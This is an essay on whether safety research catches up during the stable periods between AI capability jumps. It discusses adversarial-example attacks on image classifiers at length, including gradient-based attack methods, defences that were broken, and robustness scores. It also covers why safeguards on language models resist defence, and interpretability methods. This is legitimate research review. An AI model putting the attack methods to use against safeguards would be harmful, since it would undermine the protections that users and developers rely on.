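# Do Consolidation Phases After AI Capability Jumps Give Safety Research Time to Catch Up?

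## What counts as a capability jump, a consolidation phase and catching up

AI has advanced partly through capability jumps, which are new architectures (the basic layouts of networks) or training methods that quickly let AI systems do much more than before. In the consolidation phase that follows, developers keep the basic design while they refine it, scale it up and find uses for it. Safety research runs alongside this work and includes interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by studying what happens inside it; evaluation, which tests what a model can do and how it tends to behave; and alignment, which aims to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend.

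Safety researchers mostly start behind, since it is hard to test a method on a kind of system that does not exist yet. Some people expect them to catch up while the design stays the same. Whether they do depends largely on when each jump came, when a safety method became good enough, and whether the method still worked after the next jump.

### The four jumps

A convolutional network recognises images by sliding small pattern detectors across them. Early layers respond to edges, later layers respond to larger shapes, and the final layers choose a label. Nobody writes the detectors by hand; training adjusts them until the network labels example pictures correctly. The jump came in 2012 with AlexNet. Krizhevsky and colleagues, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained this network, which had 60 million parameters (adjustable numbers), on 1.3 million pictures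 in 1,000 categories. On new pictures, its five best guesses missed the right label 18.9% of the time, considerably better than any earlier result. The computer scientist David Bau (2024), in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describes this as an earthquake for interpretability. A long tradition had favoured models that a person could read, such as decision trees, and AlexNet showed how well a network could perform even though nobody had designed its internal variables to be readable.

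Transformers changed how neural networks handle language. Earlier designs such as the LSTM (long short-term memory network) read a sentence word by word and carry a running summary forward. A transformer takes in a whole passage at once and computes, for each word, how much weight to give the others, an operation called attention. These computations do not depend on one another, so they run well in parallel on many chips. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design in June 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. On a standard English-to-German test, it scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. That was just over 2 points above the previous best, a gain that gave little indication of how important the design would become.

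The chat models of 2022 were still transformers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had learned to predict the next word of a text, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) narrows the difference in three steps. People choose which of several outputs they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences as a numerical reward, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. OpenAI's researchers applied RLHF to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The resulting model, InstructGPT, had the same architecture as GPT-3 but followed explicit constraints in an instruction more reliably. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public, also trained with RLHF. The InstructGPT researchers had presented RLHF as a way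 to align models, so in this case alignment work helped to produce the capability jump.

A reasoning model is a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI announced the first well-known one, o1, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American school students, with a single attempt at each, compared with 12% for the company's earlier model GPT-4o. o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each answer, which gave developers something new to scale.

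| Jump | Date | What changed | Time until the next jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 2012 | Architecture | About 5 years |
| Transformers | June 2017 | Architecture | 5 years 5 months |
| Chat models trained with RLHF | November 2022 | Training method | 22 months |
| Reasoning models | September 2024 | Training method | No later jump on this list; 27 months by December 2026 |

These dates are partly conventions. Dating RLHF models from the InstructGPT paper of March 2022 lengthens the gap before o1 from 22 months to 30. In an earlier analysis, the research group Epoch AI placed a speed-up in capabilities in April 2024, five months before o1 appeared. GPT-3 impressed people enormously, but it is missing from the table because it was a much larger version of an existing design, and scaling of that sort belongs to a consolidation phase.

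The table also doesn't show that some safety methods have faced more change than others. The basic transformer architecture has stayed the same since 2017, but developers have changed how they train models twice in that time. Those two changes affect tools that depend on the training method, but not tools that depend only on the architecture.

### Windows, lags and the three tests

The window is the calendar time between one capability jump and the next. The lag is the time from a jump until a safety method passes a stated test of catching up on that kind of system. The test has to be stated, because people say "caught up" of anything from a promising paper to a tool that a company relies on. Catching up here means passing three tests in turn:

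1. Existence: somebody has made the method work on this kind of system.
2. Independent testing: people other than the inventors have tried to reproduce or break the method, and it held up.
3. Use: the method informs decisions about then-current frontier models (the most capable models at that date), for instance whether to release one.

A tool must pass the tests in order. If a company bases a release on an in-house tool that no outsider has examined, the tool has passed only the existence test. The use test belongs in the definition because an unused method protects nobody. But it measures the willingness of companies as much as the quality of the science, and a sound method can go unused for years. It therefore makes sense to record a separate lag for each test, to show whether the delay lay in the research or in its adoption.

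Suppose, for example, that the next jump comes five years after the last one. Researchers publish a new safety method one year into the window. By year three, outsiders have tried to break it and failed. A developer first bases a release decision on it in year four. The lag is then one year for existence, three for independent testing and four for use. Subtracting the lag for use from the window leaves 5 − 4 = 1 year in which the method is in use before a new kind of system arrives.

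How much usable time the next window adds depends on whether a method made for one kind of system transfers, that is, still works after the next jump. Suppose the next window also lasts five years. Without transfer, researchers start again, need another four years, and get one more year of use, for a total of two years out of ten. If the method transfers after a year of adaptation, the total rises to five. Halving the lag to two years in both windows gives a total of six, even without transfer.

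Shorter windows change that ranking. With a two-year window, a method with a two-year lag comes into use just as the next jump arrives, so halving the lag achieves nothing unless the method transfers. The window between ChatGPT and o1 was about this long, at 22 months.

### Whether progress pauses between jumps

The idea that breakthroughs alternate with refinement is older than modern AI. In *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs*, Anderson and Tushman (1990) studied the cement (1888–1980), glass and minicomputer industries. They described a cycle in which a breakthrough opens an "era of ferment", when rival designs compete until one becomes dominant. Incremental improvement follows until the next breakthrough. Most of the technical progress in these industries came during the eras of ferment. If AI behaved the same way, progress would be slow during its consolidation phases,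 and the systems that safety researchers study would change little.

In AI the designs do settle. The evidence that capability settles with them is poor.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, come closest to describing progress as a series of rare breakthroughs. They asked how far better algorithms had cut the computing power a language model needs to reach a given performance. They trained small LSTMs and transformers, measured how each improved with scale, and extrapolated to 2023 training budgets. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounted for 72% of the efficiency gains they measured, calculated on a logarithmic scale because such gains multiply. A transformer with 2017-style components improved with scale almost exactly as a modern one did. They conclude that algorithmic progress consists of long periods of refinement between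 rare changes of architecture.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, give the transformer a much smaller role. They estimate that it accounts for about 20% of the gains from algorithms over nine years, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress, and they saw no clear slowdown after its release.

Part of this disagreement comes from how one measures the size of a jump. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of computation. It was about 8-fold at a modest level of performance, 29-fold at a better one, roughly 77-fold at 2017 training budgets and over 300-fold at 2023 budgets. The last figure is a long extrapolation, since their largest transformers had only 29 million parameters. If the pattern holds, much of the benefit of a jump arrives during the consolidation phase, as developers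 spend more on the new design. The pattern would also explain why the first transformer looked like a slightly better translator.

Developers did spend more. Epoch AI found that training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, grew about 4.1-fold a year for notable models between 2010 and May 2024. At that rate, it grows more than a thousandfold in five years. Growth among the ten largest models slowed around 2018, but only to about 4.2-fold a year. Epoch suggests, without much confidence, that there was an overhang before 2018, meaning a stock of unused resources, in this case chips, that can make later progress sudden. On this account, researchers were running small experiments relative to the computing power available, then noticed that larger ones gave better results. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, in its November 2026 update, puts the growth in training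 compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total.

Compute is an input to capability, so spending on it could rise even while capability plateaus. For the convolutional period, Hernandez and Brown (2020), cited by Gundlach and colleagues, found that the computation needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so refinement within that period evidently improved efficiency a lot.

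For recent years, the Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability directly by combining scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. In Epoch AI's data as of 1 September 2026, the best models scored as follows.

| Model | Release | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 129 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |

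The closest thing to a plateau is the year after GPT-4's release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, while the next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024 by a third of a point, far inside the margin of error. From then until mid-2026 the lead changed 17 times, and The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports a median lead of about seven weeks.

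Even in that flat year, only the top scores stayed flat. Meta's largest Llama 2 model scored 114 in July 2023, and a Llama 3.1 model scored 129 a year later. Capabilities that one company had held were spreading to anyone who could download a model, so the year was hardly quiet from a safety point of view.

Progress has been faster since September 2024. Epoch AI fits a trend of 6 points a year to non-reasoning models and 14 points a year to the frontier since the first reasoning models. Its more careful study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), tested several growth curves on four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration on three. The best-fitting curve had a one-off rise when reasoning models arrived and then a trend two to three times as steep as before, so the present consolidation phase has been faster than the one before the jump. This may not be true of all capabilities,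 because the three measures lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning therefore works well. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although it had little data from before the jump.

Since 2012, AI has had long stretches of stable design but no clear case of capability standing still, so "slow period" has to mean a period in which the design changes slowly. This makes the use test harder to pass than it sounds, because a method that worked on the first models of a window must also work on successors trained with many times the compute.

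People expect three different things from consolidation phases. Optimists expect safety work to catch up, in which case lags should be shorter than windows. Others expect safety work to stall without better models, in which case useful methods should cluster after new models arrive. Nora Belrose has cited the record of research before 2020 in support of this view. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, expects slow periods to produce complacency and an overhang, which would leave people less prepared for a more sudden jump.

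## Defending image classifiers against adversarial examples, 2013 to 2026

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Researchers have worked on this problem in images since 2013, under rules that have barely changed and with scores that anyone can compare. If a long period of stable design were enough for safety research to catch up, it should have caught up here.

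### How the attack works

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described adversarial examples in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, about a year after AlexNet. They took a picture that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label, and used an optimisation algorithm to find a very small change to the pixels that produced that label. This worked for every network and picture they tried. AlexNet labelled a whole set of altered pictures "ostrich", although a person could hardly tell them from the originals.

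Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. When noise made handwritten digits barely readable to a person, 51% were still classified correctly, but adversarial changes about sixteen times smaller reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the adversarial images also fooled other networks, including some trained on separate data, so the flaw was not specific to one training run.

Attackers find these changes with the same mathematics that developers use for training. Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. A program computes the gradient, which describes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone, computes the gradient for the pixels instead, and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini points out in a talk,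 *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, that anyone who can train a model with gradients can also use them to attack it.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that such small changes are enough because neural networks behave in a largely linear way, so the effects of many small changes add up. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. If an attacker shifts each number by 3% of its range in the more harmful direction, the output of a linear model moves by about 0.03 × 3,072 ≈ 92 times the average size of a weight. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out.

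In the best-studied version of the problem, the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a limit usually written as 8/255. Ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered every picture within that limit.

### Adversarial training

The defence that has lasted best is to train the network on attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried this with a fast attack that takes a single step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that at larger perturbation sizes, networks trained this way learned to handle that particular attack and had no resistance to stronger ones. They restated the task as a min-max problem:

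$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for a picture, y for its correct label, δ for the attacker's change and L for the loss. The inner part finds the largest loss that an attacker can cause while changing no colour value by more than ε. The outer part looks for the weights that make this worst-case loss as small as possible, averaged over all pictures. For CIFAR-10, the training went as follows:

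1. Take a batch of labelled pictures and move each one to a random starting point within the limit of 8.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every colour value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value has moved more than 8 away from the original, pull it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken seven steps.
5. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures, with their correct labels, and go on to the next batch.

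Steps 2 to 4 are an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). It only approximates the inner maximum, and a poor approximation would leave the network open to better attacks. To test the approximation, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The runs ended in different places but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. They did not prove this, but it has held up fairly well.

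With normal training, the network Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Adversarial training lowered that to 87.3%, and the network still misclassified more than half the images under a 20-step attack, with an accuracy of 45.8%. Larger networks did better, and the team wrote that "secure neural networks are within reach". Their paper came out in June 2017, the same month as the transformer paper, so the first durable defence arrived just as the consolidation phase for convolutional networks was ending.

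### The record of broken defences

Most other defences failed the first time a competent attacker tested them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which are useless to an attacker but leave the adversarial examples in place.

One common defence cleans up a picture before classifying it, using an operation that has no usable gradient. Standard attacks rely on the gradient, so they fail and the defence looks strong. Athalye and colleagues ran the clean-up step as normal but computed gradients as if it left the picture unchanged, which is nearly true because a cleaned picture looks much like the original. Against defences that relied on randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They defeated six of the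 seven defences completely and one partly, reducing four to 0% accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training kept 47% accuracy, in line with the original claim.

An attack designed for a specific defence is called an adaptive attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) explained how to conduct one properly, and practice seemed to improve. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr et al., 2020) reports that the share of new defences that their inventors had tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

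Tramèr and colleagues then took thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and broke every one. Most of them added no robustness. The team needed only existing tools and careful thought about how each defence worked. Inventors had often tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting the attack. Some had combined their idea with adversarial training and got less robustness than adversarial training gives alone.

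Carlini (2020) expected to answer the title question of *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* with "undeniably" but ended up unsure. The post gives three causes for the defences' failures: good evaluation is difficult; each big conference was receiving 50 to 100 defence papers, more than the qualified reviewers could handle; and a researcher who breaks their own defence after six months of work has nothing to publish.

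The problem continued after 2020. In the talk, Carlini demonstrates an attack on a defence from a top computer-security conference. The inventors' own attack had increased the model's accuracy, although an attack is meant to reduce it. Carlini reversed the attack's direction by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell from 92% to 5%.

Some recent work tests defenses more carefully. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) proposes a new final stage for classifiers and warns that standard attacks would fail against it for reasons other than robustness, so Wang also attacks it through several substitute models. This follows the guidelines, although the person testing the defense is still the one who proposed it.

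### Scores from 2017 to 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that started in 2020, made results easier to compare. It tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks, and accepts adaptive attacks from outsiders where AutoAttack may have been too weak. All scores below are for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255.

| Year | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
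| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2024 | Amini and colleagues | 93.6% | 75.3% |

The 2017 score was measured with PGD, which tends to give scores about a point higher than AutoAttack. Robust accuracy rose by about 14 points in the first two years and about 16 in the next five. Carlini recalls in the talk that the trend up to 2020 had looked roughly linear and seemed to be heading for about 90%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) checked all 98 models on this leaderboard in July 2026 and found none published after 2024, so the last row was still the record.

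Robust models are still substantially less accurate than undefended ones on unaltered images, though the gap has shrunk. On CIFAR-10, the best undefended model reaches 99.5% and the most robust model 93.6%, so the robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes. Part of the difference comes from architecture. Robust models across the leaderboard trail the best undefended model by an average of 12.0 points, but the gap falls to 7.6 points when Bunzel compares them with undefended models of the same or a similar design. On ImageNet, a larger collection, the ten most robust models average 77.9% on unaltered images, compared with 91.0% for the best undefended model, and they are defended against perturbations of only up to 4/255.

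A company that worries more about everyday errors than about attackers has little reason to accept this tradeoff. Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, so a network trained to resist small changes to every pixel may still be vulnerable to large changes to a few pixels.

### Certified robustness

A defence that survives every known attack may still fail against a new one. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change smaller than a stated size can alter the model's answer for a given picture, so no attack within that limit can succeed. Two of the defences at ICLR 2018 came with such proofs, so Athalye and colleagues did not attack them.

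The best-known method that works on large networks is randomised smoothing. A program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. A small change to the original barely shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so it cannot shift the vote very far. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out in 2019 exactly how far. In its simplest form, their result says that the label cannot change as long as the attacker's change is smaller than

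$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote (it must exceed one half), and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. This measures the total size of the change as a straight-line distance, with colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1. An attacker who moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by the full 8/255 makes a change of size 1.74, so a certificate of 0.64 covers little more than a third of what the usual benchmark allows.

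Unlike testing, the guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. But it ensures only that the label will stay the same, and the label may have been wrong to begin with. The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, because the program estimates p from a sample of noisy copies. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews the state of defences and concludes that such certificates usually cover only changes smaller than those a person would fail to notice, and require a lot of computation. No defence in its review combines proof, practical robustness and the ability to scale.

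### The comparison with cryptography, and the language-model version

In *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, a 2022 slide deck, Carlini compares the field's progress with that of image generation and symmetric-key cryptography. By 2022, image generators could produce a photo of a corgi riding a bike in Times Square, but classifiers still had the flaw that researchers had found in 2013. Symmetric-key cryptography, in which both parties share a secret key, took less than six years to produce AES, a cipher Carlini calls "basically perfect". After more than six years of work on adversarial examples, researchers were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break.

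The comparison with cryptography is a little unfair to machine learning. Cryptographers can choose whatever structure makes a cipher hard to break, while a classifier has to learn its function from examples and agree with human eyesight on every slightly altered version of every picture. Because this problem is harder, progress would probably have been slower even if everyone had evaluated their defences properly.

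In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2026, first released in 2025), Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr compare image classifiers with large language models, including the safeguards on chat models. They argue that the problem is even harder for language models.

The first claim is that defending language models is a less clearly defined problem than defending image classifiers. An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the label while keeping the change to each pixel within a set limit. An attack on a language model succeeds if it produces a "harmful" output, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and the attacker may type anything.

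They also consider the problem harder to solve. Text comes in discrete units, so an attacker can't nudge a word by 3% in the direction of the gradient. As a result, automated attacks work poorly, and people still find better ones by hand. The weakness of automated attacks also hurts defenders, because adversarial training needs strong attacks that take little compute to generate.

The third claim is that defences are harder to evaluate for language models than for image classifiers. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an output is harmful, and many of these judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so two teams may be testing different systems under the same name. In the talk, Carlini claims he can tell within two days whether an image defence works, and doubts that anyone can do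 this for a language model.

Rando and colleagues consider several objections to their own position. The field may look worse because it has moved from toy problems to real ones, preventing certain outputs in all contexts may be simpler than classifying every picture correctly, and newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They accept the last point for typical attacks but see little improvement against the worst ones. Carlini adds that text gives an attacker fewer options than pixels do, so the language-model problem could be easier, though it would be hard to know that anyone had solved it.

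A different reply is that the image work produced real gains, and Carlini's slides also make this case. Researchers who try hard now know how to evaluate a defence correctly, and certified robustness on ImageNet surprised Carlini most. Some of the gains transferred. The leaderboard's ImageNet models include an adversarially trained vision transformer, so the training method still works on a newer architecture. The principle of tailoring attacks to each defence also applies to language models. Certificates and gradient attacks transfer much less well because they depend on a bounded, continuous input.

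### Whether time, effort or the problem was the limit

Lack of time was probably not the main constraint. The benchmark has stayed fixed for years and convolutional networks have remained in use throughout, yet progress has slowed.

Researchers also put in plenty of effort, at least by volume, with Carlini counting more than 9,000 papers. Much of that work went into defences that did nothing, and better evaluation before 2018 would have prevented some of the waste. But the slowdown continued after 2020, when researchers had good guidelines and a common leaderboard, so poor evaluation cannot fully explain it.

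Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence on the problem itself in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained hundreds of networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million artificial pictures each, and fitted curves to predict how robustness grows with scale. By choosing the sizes more efficiently and training on 500 million pictures, they reached 73.7% robustness, about 3 points above the previous record. Their curves level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power. They estimate that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available. This estimate extrapolates far beyond their experiments, but scaling alone would be impractical even if it were a thousand times too high.

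Bartoldson and colleagues then looked at the 2,629 test pictures that their best model misclassified under attack. Three people and GPT-4 tried to classify them, and the team judged 727 to be invalid because the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. Some clearly showed a different animal. The team estimated that people would score about 90% on the full attacked test set, close to the ceiling that the curves predict. All three people belonged to the research team, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

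Perhaps 10 points of the shortfall come from how researchers defined the problem, since the rule allows attacks that no classifier should be expected to resist. The remaining gap of about 15 points, between the record of 75% and the human level of about 90%, seems hard to close with current methods. Even the recent gains depended partly on capability research, because the artificial training pictures came from diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator. This gives some support to the view that safety work stalls without better models.

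### Dates for the three tests

The dates depend on what counts as working. Nobody has built a classifier that resists small changes as well as a person does, so the table counts a method as working if it delivers the partial protection its inventors claimed. Lags are measured from AlexNet in 2012.

| Test | Adversarial training | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | June 2017 (lag of about 5 years) | 2019 (about 7 years) |
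| Independent testing | February 2018 (about 5½ years) | From 2019, since anyone can check the proof |
| Use in decisions about frontier models | No known case by December 2026 | No known case by December 2026 |

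## Looking inside image classifiers, 2013 to 2023

Researchers trying to understand image classifiers studied the same networks as researchers attacking them, often using the same gradients. But they had no equivalent of robust accuracy, which measures how well a defence works against an attack. Explanations were easy to produce but hard to test, because nobody knows beforehand what the correct explanation of a network's answer looks like.

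About a year after AlexNet, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) reported that there was still "little insight" into how such networks worked inside. It introduced a way to show which parts of a picture activate a given detector, and it also tested how covering parts of a picture changed the network's answer.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the pixels that most affect a network's answer for one picture. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. In such a model, the largest weights show which pixels matter most. A deep network is not linear, but very close to any one picture it behaves almost as if it were, and the gradient supplies the weights. The method has three steps:

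1. Run the picture through the network and take the score S for one class, such as "dog".
2. Compute the gradient of S with respect to every colour value in the picture.
3. For each pixel, keep the largest absolute value among its three colours, and display the results as an image.

$$M_{ij} = \max_{c}\left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial I_{ijc}}\right|$$

Here I is the picture, i and j give the pixel's position and c its colour channel.

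Simonyan and colleagues used the information in the maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest, without training their network on object positions. Their method failed on 46.4% of pictures, compared with 29.9% for the winning system, which was trained on labelled positions.

Later methods tried to make the maps cleaner. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, which gives crisp, attractive images. However, its maps for "cat" and "dog" look nearly the same when a picture contains both animals. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, dealt with this by working on the network's last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. That layer holds a stack of feature maps, which are coarse grids (14 × 14 in AlexNet) that show where in the picture each pattern appears. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight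 and adds them up:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Aᵏ is the k-th feature map, y is the score for the chosen class and Z is the number of cells in the grid. The weight αₖ is the gradient of y averaged over the map, so it is large if strengthening that feature would raise the score. ReLU sets negative values to zero, which leaves only the regions that support the class.

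Selvaraju and colleagues also used Grad-CAM to find a flaw in a network they had trained to tell doctors from nurses. The network learned from search engine pictures and did worse than expected on new ones. The maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added female doctors and male nurses, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%. This is close to what safety researchers want from interpretability, though the team had built the network for the demonstration, and counting the men and women in the training pictures would have revealed the same problem.

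### The sanity checks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. If someone replaces the learned weights with random numbers, the network no longer knows anything, so a map that explains its answers should change completely. The main test went as follows:

1. Make a saliency map with the trained network.
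2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random numbers and make the map again.
3. Continue downwards, one block of layers at a time, until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original, both by eye and with measures such as rank correlation.

In a second test, the team shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing about how pictures relate to their true labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

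| Method | What it computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The gradient at each pixel | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | A weighted sum of feature maps | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, without negative values on the way back | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Failed |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | Gradients multiplied by the picture itself | Mixed |

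The maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed, no matter how much of the network the team randomised. With the two methods in the last row, a bird remained visible after several blocks had been randomised, although the signs of the values no longer matched those in the original map. These methods multiply the gradient by the picture, so the picture's outline shows through whatever the gradient is. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Its output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps.

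The failure of Guided Grad-CAM affects how to interpret an earlier study. Selvaraju and colleagues had shown 43 crowd workers maps of pictures that contained two kinds of object, and asked which object each map depicted. The workers were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation. The useful information probably came from the coarse part of the map, which Grad-CAM produces, because the fine detail that made the maps convincing depended little on what the network had learned.

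*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the sanity checks depend on the data. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. One likely reason is that when a picture has a single prominent object, a good map and an edge detector will both outline it, so the test can't easily distinguish them. The paper also points out that nobody knows what the correct maps are. These findings make failing the original test, which was never strong evidence for the methods that passed, weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed.

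The checks came almost five years after the first gradient maps for ImageNet networks. They needed only a trained network and some random numbers, so researchers could have run them in 2014. As with adversarial defences, the delay was due more to weak evaluation habits than to lack of time.

### Feature visualisation

Saliency maps explain a classifier's answer for one picture, while feature visualisation shows what kind of picture a neuron responds to in general. A program starts from random noise, computes how each pixel affects the neuron's activity, adjusts the pixels to increase that activity, and repeats. Researchers had the core idea by 2009, and Simonyan and colleagues applied it to ImageNet classes in 2013.

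Without constraints, this produces a kind of adversarial example, a mess of fine patterns that activates the neuron strongly but means nothing to a person. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes several remedies. A program can penalise fine noise, or shift and rotate the image slightly before each step, which favours patterns that still activate the neuron after small movements. It can also use a second model trained to capture what real pictures look like. Stronger constraints give more natural images but make it harder to tell whether a detail came from the network or from the constraint.

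The simpler alternative is to search a large collection for the photographs that activate the neuron most. These can mislead, because when things often appear together in photographs, it is hard to tell which of them the neuron responds to. For example, many of the photographs that most strongly activate one neuron in GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, show clocks, but the neuron responds to curves.

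Some neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to unrelated things. One neuron in GoogLeNet, for example, responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Such neurons make it doubtful that the individual neuron is the right unit for explaining a network.

### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the human viewer with a measurement. They assembled a collection of pictures in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. They then scored every unit (one detector in a convolutional layer) against 1,197 concepts:

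1. Run all the pictures through the network and record where the unit is active.
2. Keep only the strongest 0.5% of its activity, which picks out some region in some of the pictures.
3. For each concept, divide the area that the unit's regions and the labelled regions share by the total area that either of them covers.
4. If the result exceeds 0.04, count the unit as a detector of that concept.

The threshold is low, since two regions of equal size reach it if they share about 8% of their area. Using other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

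Crowd workers accepted 71% of the labels for AlexNet's interpretable units in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, partly because the collection had few words for simple patterns.

The most informative experiment tested whether single neurons are easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons. Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that they are not. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of those units, using a rotation that lost no information and left the network's accuracy unchanged. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Training had therefore aligned many concepts with individual neurons, even though the task did not require it.

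In comparisons using the same method, ResNet, a much deeper design, had the most concept detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. This suggested that newer networks might be getting easier to understand. But the count depends partly on size, since tripling the number of units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer also produced many more detectors.

### The curve circuit in InceptionV1

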